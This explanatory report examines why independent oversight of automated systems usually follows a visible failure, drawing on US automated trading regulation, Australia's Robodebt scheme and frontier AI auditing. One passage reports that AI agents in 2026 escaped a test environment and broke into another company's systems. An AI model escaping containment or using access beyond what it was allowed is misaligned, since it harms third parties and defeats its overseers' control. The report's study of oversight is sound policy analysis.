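# Why oversight of automated systems tends to follow a visible failure

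## What counts as independent oversight, and what counts as a visible failure?

Independent oversight of automated systems is the scrutiny of decision-making software and machinery by people who neither build nor run them. These systems trade shares, calculate welfare payments, identify suspects for the police, and keep power grids and aircraft stable. Many ran for years before any outside body had the legal power to examine them, and in several well-known cases outside bodies gained that power only after an error made the news. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that rigorous outside scrutiny of products such as cars, aircraft and food often began only after major disasters, and they argue that AI needs more foresight. How common this pattern is depends largely on how one defines oversight, failure and delay.

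### Automated systems

An automated system is software or machinery that makes or carries out decisions with little or no human judgement in each case. People still exercise judgement earlier, when they design the system and choose its rules. The system does not have to involve AI, so a formula that stops someone's benefit payments counts.

Governments differ on which automated systems their rules cover. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that automate decisions about people and businesses. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that assists or replaces an official's judgement, from fixed rules to neural networks, even if an officer makes the final decision. This includes a program that only summarises a file for the officer. The directive doesn't cover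 programs that only do arithmetic or check an age limit stated explicitly in the regulations, because they replace no judgement.

That exclusion makes sense for administrative law but is awkward for a history of failures, since a simple program with a wrong formula can quickly harm many people. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, a voluntary code for public agencies, has a broader scope. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, 2021) credits the charter with recognising that even relatively simple systems can do harm. Simple calculators therefore count as automated systems. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is at the other extreme. Brundage and colleagues set the cut-off at a year behind the state of the art.

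### Four activities that go by the name of oversight

The operator's own controls are the tests, approvals and shut-off switches that an organisation applies to its own system. Insiders have the advantage of seeing everything, but they work for the managers who want the product released. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on AI companies' safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet a launch date.

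In a voluntary review, the operator invites outsiders in and sets the terms. In 2026 autonomous agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists the conditions of the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions that the parties had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. These limits don't show that the researchers got anything wrong, but they make it hard for a reader to tell whether something is missing from the report because the researchers didn't find it or because they weren't allowed to investigate or disclose it.

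Publication is disputed well beyond that case. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A month earlier, more than 100 AI experts had signed a public letter asking for more independent oversight of the leading companies, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs at the world’s top AI companies*.

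When the law requires independent review, the operator must open up to an outside body, whether or not it would have invited one. Much then depends on how legislators word the duty. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which is a weaker duty than review but a binding one. The Hugging Face breach did not trigger it because, as Goyal and colleagues explain, the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

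Investigation after harm covers court cases, public inquiries and crash investigations. Investigators may have strong powers, but they usually examine one event and then disband. Their work can be voluntary, as at OpenAI. Outsiders may see how a system works for the first time during an inquiry, but there may be nobody monitoring it afterwards.

Independent oversight is scrutiny by a body that neither builds nor runs the system and that can obtain information about it. Brundage and colleagues argue that a company's account of its own system draws on inside knowledge but lacks credibility, while outsiders may have no conflict of interest but too little access to judge the risk.

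Goyal and colleagues tested how much access an auditor needs by training small neural networks to play the auditor. They varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor network was. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, across 1,650 small models, extra queries and computing power helped more than seeing the internals. Seeing the internals was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The models in both tasks were tiny, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to large commercial systems. Still, it seems that no single level of access qualifies a body as an overseer, and that an overseer who suspects cheating needs to see more of the internals.

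An oversight body can also be independent but lack legal force. In England, the West Midlands Police Data Ethics Committee advises the force on its algorithms but has no specific legal powers. Such oversight may do some good, but an operator can ignore it, so it does not count as the end of the delay when measuring how long oversight took to arrive. Advance oversight is independent oversight in force before a given kind of system has had a visible failure, and reactive oversight is independent oversight that authorities create in response to one.

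### The main instruments

Overseers have a fairly small box of tools:

- A permit is an official approval that the operator must obtain before putting the system to use.
- An audit is a systematic check, by a qualified party and on evidence, of whether an organisation's claims are true or its practices meet a standard.
- An impact assessment is a written estimate of the harm a system might do, usually from before its first use.
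- Incident reporting is a channel, compulsory or voluntary, through which operators and others tell an authority about harmful events.
- An inspection is an examination in which officials go and look for themselves, either on a routine schedule (police-patrol oversight) or only once somebody complains (fire-alarm oversight).
- A public register is a published list of the systems in use, like those of Amsterdam and Helsinki.

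Oversight tools that share a name may be run by different parties. A study of more than 40 policies by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership found that public agencies have mostly used impact assessments to assess themselves, and often have not published the results. Incident reporting varies just as much, from an anonymous mailbox for pilots' mistakes to a duty to report a death within days. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, sets out seven choices that the designer of a scheme has to make, including who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and whether the scheme covers events that did no harm.

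### Visible failures, near misses and focusing events

A visible failure is a harmful error that the public and officials learn of at about the same time and attribute to the system. An error that hurts thousands of people is not yet a visible failure if they each blame themselves or a clerk.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines AI incidents and related terms by harm alone. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) separates actual harm (incidents, serious incidents and disasters) from potential harm (hazards and serious hazards). It defines an AI incident as an event or circumstance in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An event can meet this definition even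 if nobody outside the organisation where it happened hears of it. A near miss, which is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, resembles the OECD's serious hazard, but a serious hazard can also be a standing circumstance, such as a known fault that has not yet been triggered. People in AI policy also use the term "warning shot" for an incident that does limited harm itself but reveals a much larger danger.

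Political scientists call an event that moves governments a "focusing event", a term John Kingdon coined in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, according to DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*. Kingdon thought that statistics and programme evaluations often fail to get a problem noticed without a push from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own bad experience. Most disaster researchers now use a tighter definition from Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a definable place or community, or reveals that it could be harmed, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. That last condition matters because it leaves officials no time to deal with the problem, or hide it, before anyone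 else asks about it. Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because no one can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

Slow harms fit this definition badly. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that even COVID-19, which dominated politics and the news, does not meet it, because the pandemic was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts. They also see no sharp boundary, since bad numbers that accumulate fast enough can affect a government much as a sudden shock does. Automated decisions about individuals often cause harm slowly, one letter or one arrest at a time, and may become a visible failure only when a court or a newspaper adds up the cases.

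Kingdon's other idea was the policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. He pictured these as three streams that mostly run separately. Policy entrepreneurs are people who invest time and resources in getting a change adopted. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe how they join the streams by tying their favoured solution to a problem that already has attention. It helps to have the solution ready, because attention moves on quickly and most windows close with nothing done.

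The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 is a clear example of a visible failure. According to Birkland, legislation on oil spill clean-up had been stalled in the US Congress for fourteen years, until public outrage at the damage ended the deadlock and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already polarised.

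A lecture by Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, pairs a long list of laws with the earthquakes that preceded them. For example, California passed the Field Act on school buildings in 1933, after the Long Beach earthquake that year, and the Hospital Safety Act in 1973, after the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. This looks like stronger evidence, but because the list starts from laws, it cannot show how many earthquakes changed nothing, so researchers have had to test the theory in other ways.

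### Five dates and the oversight lag

The five entries in the table can be used to compare cases as different as a trading program and a power grid. The right-hand column gives an invented example, in which a county water authority puts a control program in charge of its reservoir gates.

| Entry | What fixes it | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | First live use, pilots included | March 2010 |
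| First documented warning | Earliest dated record in which someone identifies the fault or danger | September 2014: an engineer's memo about a faulty sensor |
| Visible failure | Day the public and officials learn of the harm and blame the system | June 2017: the gates open at night and flood a village |
| First binding independent oversight | Day an outside body's legal powers take effect | March 2019: a dam inspectorate starts work |
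| Present state | Whether those powers survive, and in what shape | 2026: still in force, with half the inspectors |

This report follows the Government of Canada in counting a system as deployed once it affects real clients, even in a small pilot. Trials on sample data do not count. Canada also treats a significantly modified system as a new one. That is sensible, but a historian who treated every upgrade as a new system could make most delays look short, because each would be measured from the latest upgrade.

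Oversight lag is the time from a starting date to the first binding independent oversight. The county's lag is nine years if measured from deployment (March 2010 to March 2019) and four and a half years if measured from the first warning (September 2014 to March 2019). Both figures are correct, but the first is how long people downstream lived with a system that no outsider could compel anyone to explain, while the second is how long somebody had grounds for concern in writing.

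The choice of starting date can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second county deploys the same program in March 2013, receives a warning that month, and comes under the same inspectorate in March 2019. Its lag is six years on either measure. The first county's lag was nine years from deployment and four and a half from the warning, so the second county did better if we count from deployment but worse if we count from the warning. If oversight is in force before deployment, the lag from deployment is zero or less. If no binding oversight exists yet, only a minimum lag is known.

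Counting from the warning also introduces bias. After a disaster, investigators search the files for the memo that predicted it, but not for memos that wrongly predicted disasters elsewhere. Hindsight also makes a warning seem more important than it did to the person who received it along with many others.

### Three kinds of lateness

Lags of the same length can have quite different causes. Suppose the engineer's memo stays inside the water authority until January 2016, when the engineer takes it to the county council, and the council files it. The nine years then have three parts. For four and a half years, nobody knew of the fault. For the next sixteen months, somebody knew, but the warning reached no one with power over the authority. For the remaining three years and two months, the council knew, but there was still no binding oversight. The last 21 months, after the flood, might be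 only the ordinary time it takes to pass a law and hire inspectors, but the council's seventeen months before the flood are harder to excuse.

Oversight can come late because nobody knew of the danger, because nobody with power listened to those who knew, or because those who listened did not act. Each cause needs a different remedy. Better testing and near-miss reports help when nobody knows of the danger, but they would not have helped pass the oil spill bill, which was before Congress for fourteen years. A protected way for engineers to reach a regulator helps only if an engineer has something to report and the regulator is willing and has the power to act on it.

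The three are hard to tell apart because the people involved have a stake in the answer. According to DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, claims that nobody could have foreseen an event are consistently influential because they shift the blame from human failing to chance. Officials therefore have good reason to say that nobody knew, and the only evidence to the contrary is often a dated warning in the files.

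## How did automated trading come under oversight?

Dated warnings are easy to find in US share trading because the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published many of them. The SEC oversees the stock exchanges and the brokers who trade on them. For more than two decades it asked the exchanges to test their computers and report faults, but no rule required them to. It moved much faster with brokers. A binding rule for them had been in force for a year when Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers, lost $460 million from a 45-minute software error.

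### The 1987 crash and a voluntary programme

US exchanges automated gradually between the 1960s and the 1980s, installing systems that routed and executed orders, published prices and compared the two sides' records of each trade. On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or almost 23%. By the middle of the next day heavy selling had nearly shut the markets down, according to background in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2013) describes how the exchanges' computers were overloaded, which delayed orders and reports of completed trades, and how the exchanges had no adequate plans for the extra traffic.

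The SEC responded with two policy statements, in 1989 and 1991, known together as the Automation Review Policy. It asked each exchange to estimate how much traffic its systems could handle and how much they would need to handle in future, to run regular stress tests under simulated conditions, and to hire independent reviewers every year to check the systems' capacity and physical security. In the 1991 statement, the SEC added that the reviewers should report to senior management, that SEC staff should be able to see the report, and that exchanges should notify the SEC of major system changes and of serious outages as they happened. SEC staff also carried out their own inspections, which covered up to nine areas, from capacity planning to outsourcing, and usually ended with a list of recommendations.

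The programme had most of what one would want from an oversight scheme, except that it was voluntary. All the exchanges took part, and the SEC considered the programme generally successful. But in 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited cases in which participants had not adequately addressed or carried out the inspectors' recommendations. It urged the SEC to make compliance mandatory, which the SEC did in 2014.

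The SEC had some power to act in the meantime. Securities law already required exchanges to have the capacity to do their job, and in 2011 the SEC sanctioned two exchanges run by Direct Edge over systems incidents. But such sanctions come after the damage. In 1998 the SEC had also made parts of the policy binding on alternative trading systems, the private venues that compete with exchanges. This was the only binding version of the policy, and for shares it applied only to venues with at least 20% of the trading in a given stock. By 2013 no venue met that threshold.

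### Circuit breakers

The 1987 crash also led to the market-wide circuit breaker, which halts all trading in shares, options and index futures once prices fall by a set amount. A presidential task force argued in January 1988 that planned halts would be far better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers that October. A fall of 250 points in the Dow would stop trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points would stop it for two hours.

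Those figures amounted to falls of about 12% and 20% at the time. A working group of regulators expected quarterly reviews to keep the thresholds near those percentages as the index rose, but they did not change until 1997, when the regulators approved increases to 350 and 550 points. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall, by then only about 4.5%, stopped trading for half an hour. Prices dropped again when trading resumed, and at 3:30 p.m. the day's fall reached 550 points, closing the markets thirty minutes early. Regulators and exchanges later agreed that a fall of about 7% had not justified closing the markets.

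In April 1998 regulators approved trading halts for market falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, and made the halts shorter late in the day. After 2:30 p.m., a 10% fall would no longer stop trading. These rules were still in force in 2010, when prices collapsed in the middle of an afternoon.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010 computers handled nearly all US share trading, and the fastest traders measured delays in microseconds. On 6 May the markets were already falling on news of the Greek debt crisis. The flash crash that followed began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' final report on the sequence of events, given below in New York time.

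At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The regulators didn't name the company, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed Financial. The company's program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster when volume rose, even if prices were plunging.

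High-frequency traders, who use software to buy and sell within very short periods, and other buyers absorbed some of this selling at first. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's market depth. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, then recovered.

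Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level, but there were now few buyers. Some trades went through at "stub quotes", prices far below or above the market price that market makers post only to meet a formal duty to quote, without expecting anyone to accept them. Some securities sold for a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

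The market-wide circuit breakers did not halt trading. The Dow's low of 9,872.57 was about 9.2% below the previous day's close, just short of the 10% threshold. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because it was after 2:30, when a 20% fall was required. The five-second pause that did help was the futures exchange's own mechanism, which had already been used several times during the 2008 financial crisis.

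It is harder to say what had failed. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the identity of each account, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. But these traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The big seller's role is also in dispute. The data company Nanex argues that the seller never placed orders that buyers' existing bids could fill at once, while another study, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half the seller's orders were market orders, which are of that kind. The programs seem to have done roughly what their owners built them to do. The crash came from the way they interacted, so checking each firm's software separately could easily have missed the problem.

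Regulators acted quickly on the symptoms of the crash. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* records a June 2010 pilot of circuit breakers that halted trading in individual shares, and a September pilot for cancelling erroneous trades. In 2012 the SEC approved new thresholds for halting the whole market, set at falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. On 6 May 2010 a fund tracking that index had traded 8.5% below its previous close, so a similar fall in the index would now stop the market.

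### A rule that came before the crash

The SEC had already proposed one of its main rules on automated trading when the Flash Crash happened. The rule concerned customers' access to exchanges through brokers. Only brokers can be members of an exchange, but many let hedge funds and other customers send orders under the broker's identifier. Some brokers applied no checks before these orders reached the market, a practice traders called "naked access". A faulty program could flood an exchange with orders without the knowledge of the broker legally responsible for them.

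The SEC (2010) proposed its market access rule in January of that year. The rule would require every broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it appears to be an error or would take the broker or customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker would have to control these checks itself, review them every year, and have its chief executive certify that they complied with the rule.

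The SEC wrote that it "must be proactive" and gave the example of a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Something close to this happened at Knight two and a half years later.

Smaller errors had already made the news, and the SEC listed several. In December 2005 a trader at the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities tried to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen each. In September 2008 a burst of erroneous orders briefly cut Google's share price by 93%. The SEC said it wanted to prevent a severe, widespread failure of a kind that had not yet happened. In that sense the rule was advance oversight, though it could also be called reactive because it followed these smaller errors.

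The Flash Crash did not change the rule much. Comments were due by 29 March, more than five weeks before the crash, and nearly all of the 47 letters the SEC received supported the rule's aim. The SEC (2010) adopted the rule in November with only narrow changes, and cited the Flash Crash as an example of how fast prices can move. The crash may have hurried the final vote, or made it harder for anyone to object, but it can't have prompted the proposal, which came before it. Most brokers had to comply from 14 July 2011.

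### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what went wrong at the firm.

One of Knight's programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code but did not test whether Power Peg would still work without it.

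In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required it.

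On the morning of 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which sent out child orders without stopping. Knight's staff tried to fix the fault while the router was still connected to the market by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost over $460 million getting rid of these positions and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

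Knight had received warnings that morning. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The market access rule had been in force for over a year, and Knight had broken it. The firm had no adequate check on orders leaving SMARS. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and found them sufficient. The department had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading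 and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether other systems could make similar errors. Its chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012.

Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $12 million, less than 3% of what the error had cost the firm, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

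So the rule was early and its content was good. It required an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure, which would probably have cut the loss sharply. But it left Knight to judge its own controls. An outside inspector who asked what would stop SMARS if it went wrong might have found the gap. Knight alone is still not a fair test of the rule, because erroneous orders that a broker's controls block don't make the news.

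### From voluntary policy to Regulation SCI

The exchanges had embarrassing failures of their own that year. On 23 March 2012 a software bug forced the exchange operator BATS to abandon the sale of its shares on its own exchange. On 18 May problems at Nasdaq delayed the start of trading in Facebook and left some brokers waiting to learn whether their orders had gone through. The Swiss bank UBS put its loss at $356 million, and Nasdaq set up a $62 million scheme to compensate members, as the SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014) records.

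Two days after Knight's error, the SEC announced a public round table on trading technology, which it held in October. It proposed Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI) in March 2013 and adopted it in November 2014. The proposal cited the Flash Crash, BATS, Facebook and Knight, along with the limits of the voluntary programme and the advice from 2004. More failures followed while the SEC considered comments, including a halt of over three hours in all Nasdaq-listed shares in August 2013. In Kingdon's terms, this was a policy window for which a solution was ready, because the SEC had been refining its voluntary version for two decades.

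Regulation SCI covers exchanges, clearing agencies, the larger alternative trading systems and the companies that combine and publish market data, 44 organisations by the SEC's estimate at the proposal stage. They must:

- keep written policies to ensure that their systems have enough capacity, can withstand and recover from faults, and are secure
- correct disruptions, intrusions and breaches of the rules, and notify the SEC and affected members
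- have objective, qualified people review the systems at least once a year
- report major system changes to the SEC every quarter
- test their backup plans together with their members and with other organisations under the rule

Much of this repeats what the SEC had requested in 1989 and 1991. The SEC had first proposed more, but many of the 60 comment letters complained that the proposal was too broad and costly. The SEC replaced the proposed 30 days' advance notice of major changes with the quarterly reports. It also dropped a clause that would have guaranteed its staff access to the systems, because it considered its existing powers to examine firms and their records enough.

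Brokers like Knight stayed outside the regulation unless they ran a large trading venue. The SEC preferred to expand gradually from the organisations already in the voluntary programme, and left open whether to add brokers later. In 2023 it proposed including the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

The five dates look very different for exchanges and for brokers:

| Entry | Exchanges' systems | Brokers' trading systems |
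|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 1960s to 1980s | Mostly the 2000s |
| First documented warning | By November 1989, in the SEC's first policy statement | By January 2010, in the SEC's proposal |
| Visible failure | October 1987 | August 2012 (Knight), with smaller errors from 2005 |
| First binding independent oversight | February 2015 (Regulation SCI) | July 2011 (market access rule) |
| Present state | In force, without the proposed extension to large brokers | In force |

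Binding rules on exchanges' computers came more than 27 years after the 1987 crash. SEC staff inspected the systems for most of that time, so counting from the crash overstates the neglect. But the problem was known by 2004, when Congress's auditors pointed out that participants were not always following the inspectors' advice, and binding rules still took more than ten years to arrive. For brokers, the binding rule came about a year before the large failure, but was enforced only afterward.

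### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Flash Crash also showed how little regulators could see of the trading they oversaw. Each exchange recorded orders in its own format. The SEC had to ask the broker to learn which customer was behind an order, and two brokers might know the same customer by different names. The CFTC's staff alone received over 307,000 files within two weeks of the crash. The regulators took nearly five months to publish their final report on the crash, which had lasted about half an hour.

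The SEC's remedy was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that tracks every order in US shares and options from the customer to the final trade. The SEC had already proposed it when the final report came out in September 2010. In *The Telltale Trade*, a trade-press column from that time, Daly doubted that regulators could do much to prevent flash crashes beyond this and the new circuit breakers. But a record of orders can only help investigators explain a crash or catch a manipulator, not stop a crash from happening.

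Building the consolidated audit trail took far longer than writing the rule that required it. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in November 2016. The exchanges missed their first reporting deadline a year later and replaced their main contractor in 2019. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the 2010 flash crash.

Critics object to the audit trail over privacy and cost. Civil-liberties lawyers argue that the government should not collect the trades of millions of people it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing, and that a single database of this size is an obvious target for hackers. Brokers complain that the system costs several times what the SEC first estimated to run, and that they have to help pay for it while the exchanges control its budget. The SEC has argued that it can't police a market spread over dozens of venues by requesting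 records from one firm at a time.

The SEC's case for linking the records seems strong, given what happened in 2010. Its case for storing personal details centrally is weaker, because investigators can connect a person's trades through a code and ask the broker for the name when they need it. In February 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

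In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 order on funding the trail. The judges found that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their whole share of the cost to brokers, and that it had relied on a 2016 economic analysis even though costs had risen greatly since. They did not rule on whether the trail itself was lawful. The SEC has since allowed cuts in the trail's functions to save money. In 2026 the trail was running on interim funding and litigation was continuing.

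## Why did automated welfare decisions go unchecked for years?

When stock exchanges automated, no outside body had binding rules for their computers, but welfare agencies in Australia and the Netherlands already had outside overseers. People could appeal a benefits decision to a tribunal or a court, and an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against the government) could examine the agency. These overseers handled disputes over the two schemes below for years before anyone stopped the schemes.

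### How Robodebt made debts out of averages

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, developed it, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. A pilot began that year, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, and an automated version followed in 2016.

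Centrelink paid benefits each fortnight, based on what the claimant had earned in that fortnight, but the tax office mostly had annual figures from employers. As *ServicesAus’ tech systems made robodebt worse* describes, the new system compared the two and automatically sent a "please explain" notice to anyone whose figures differed. The person then had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. If they couldn't, or never saw the notice, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight.

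Suppose a woman works from July to December and earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, or $26,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. Because she earns nothing while on the benefit, she is entitled to the full $500 each fortnight and owes nothing.

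Averaging turns her $26,000 into $1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no job. Earnings of $1,000 reduce the benefit by half of $900, or $450, leaving $50. The program calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her $5,850.

She would be little better off if she had claimed all year and reported every wage correctly. She would have received nothing while working and $6,500 afterwards. Averaging would put her entitlement at 26 payments of $50, or $1,300, and her debt at $5,200. The method is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly change, but people who move in and out of benefits often have irregular work.

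Before the system was automated, Centrelink staff already compared its records with the tax office's and sometimes used income averages. But they usually treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and they could ask an employer for the payslips. Staff handled about 20,000 cases a year, while the automated system sent out roughly that many notices a week.

### Five years of warnings

The first warning came before the pilot. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging annual income didn't fit a law that required fortnightly assessment. A briefing to the minister in February 2015 still said the law might have to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said no change was needed. The advice didn't stop the measure because the officials who held it were preparing something their ministers wanted,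 and nobody outside the two departments involved knew about the advice.

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. People who had received bills for money they didn't owe were comparing them online and talking to newspapers. The failure was now visible, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

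Some of these people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn a debt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving member of the tribunal, ruled that an average alone could not prove that someone owed money. He decided several more cases the same way. But the tribunal's lower level did not publish these decisions, and each settled only one person's debt. The department could have appealed to the upper level, whose rulings were public, but it didn't, and it went on averaging other people's incomes. The government did not reappoint Carney when his term ended that year.

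The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated early in 2017. Its April report criticised confusing letters, poor telephone help and the difficulty of finding old payslips, but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. The government then cited the report in the scheme's defence, so the investigation may have done some harm as well as good. The Royal Commission later found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office during the investigation.

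A Senate committee recommended in June 2017 that the government suspend the scheme, but the committee could not force it to do so. In 2018 a private law firm advised the Department of Social Services in a draft that the averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

Two test cases brought by Victoria Legal Aid, a public body that represents people who can't afford a lawyer, ended the scheme. In the first, Centrelink recalculated the claimant's debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. The second claimant, Deanna Amato, had already lost a tax refund to the scheme, so her case was harder to end that way. On 19 November 2019 the government announced it would no longer raise debts from averages alone. Eight days later it conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt was unlawful.

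Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class action settlement in June 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them. But the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, lists financial hardship, mental distress and, in some cases, links to suicide among the effects.

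### What Australia has enacted since

In August 2022, a new government set up a Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) came out on 7 July with 57 recommendations. Two of them, 17.1 and 17.2, deal with automated decisions in general. Hamilton (2023) gives their text in a note for the Australian Parliament.

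Under recommendation 17.1, the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. People affected by a decision should have a clear way to seek review, departmental websites should explain in plain language how the automation works, and outside experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Under recommendation 17.2, the government should also consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical faults, fairness, bias and ease of use. Both use the word "consider", so the government could accept them without promising to pass any law.

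The Australian Government accepted both, but in November 2024 its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed them as "ongoing", while marking several changes to Cabinet procedure as implemented. Ministers must now state whether a new policy needs a change in the law. The Commission had also wanted any legal advice on that question attached to the proposal. The government agreed only in principle, because it thought Cabinet would find short summaries more useful. That is a weak response to Robodebt, because the legal advice existed and the summary left it out.

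The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a framework until January 2025. In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) wrote that the department was still developing it, and that July the government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* still listed it as something to develop. There was also still no body with the audit powers described in recommendation 17.2.

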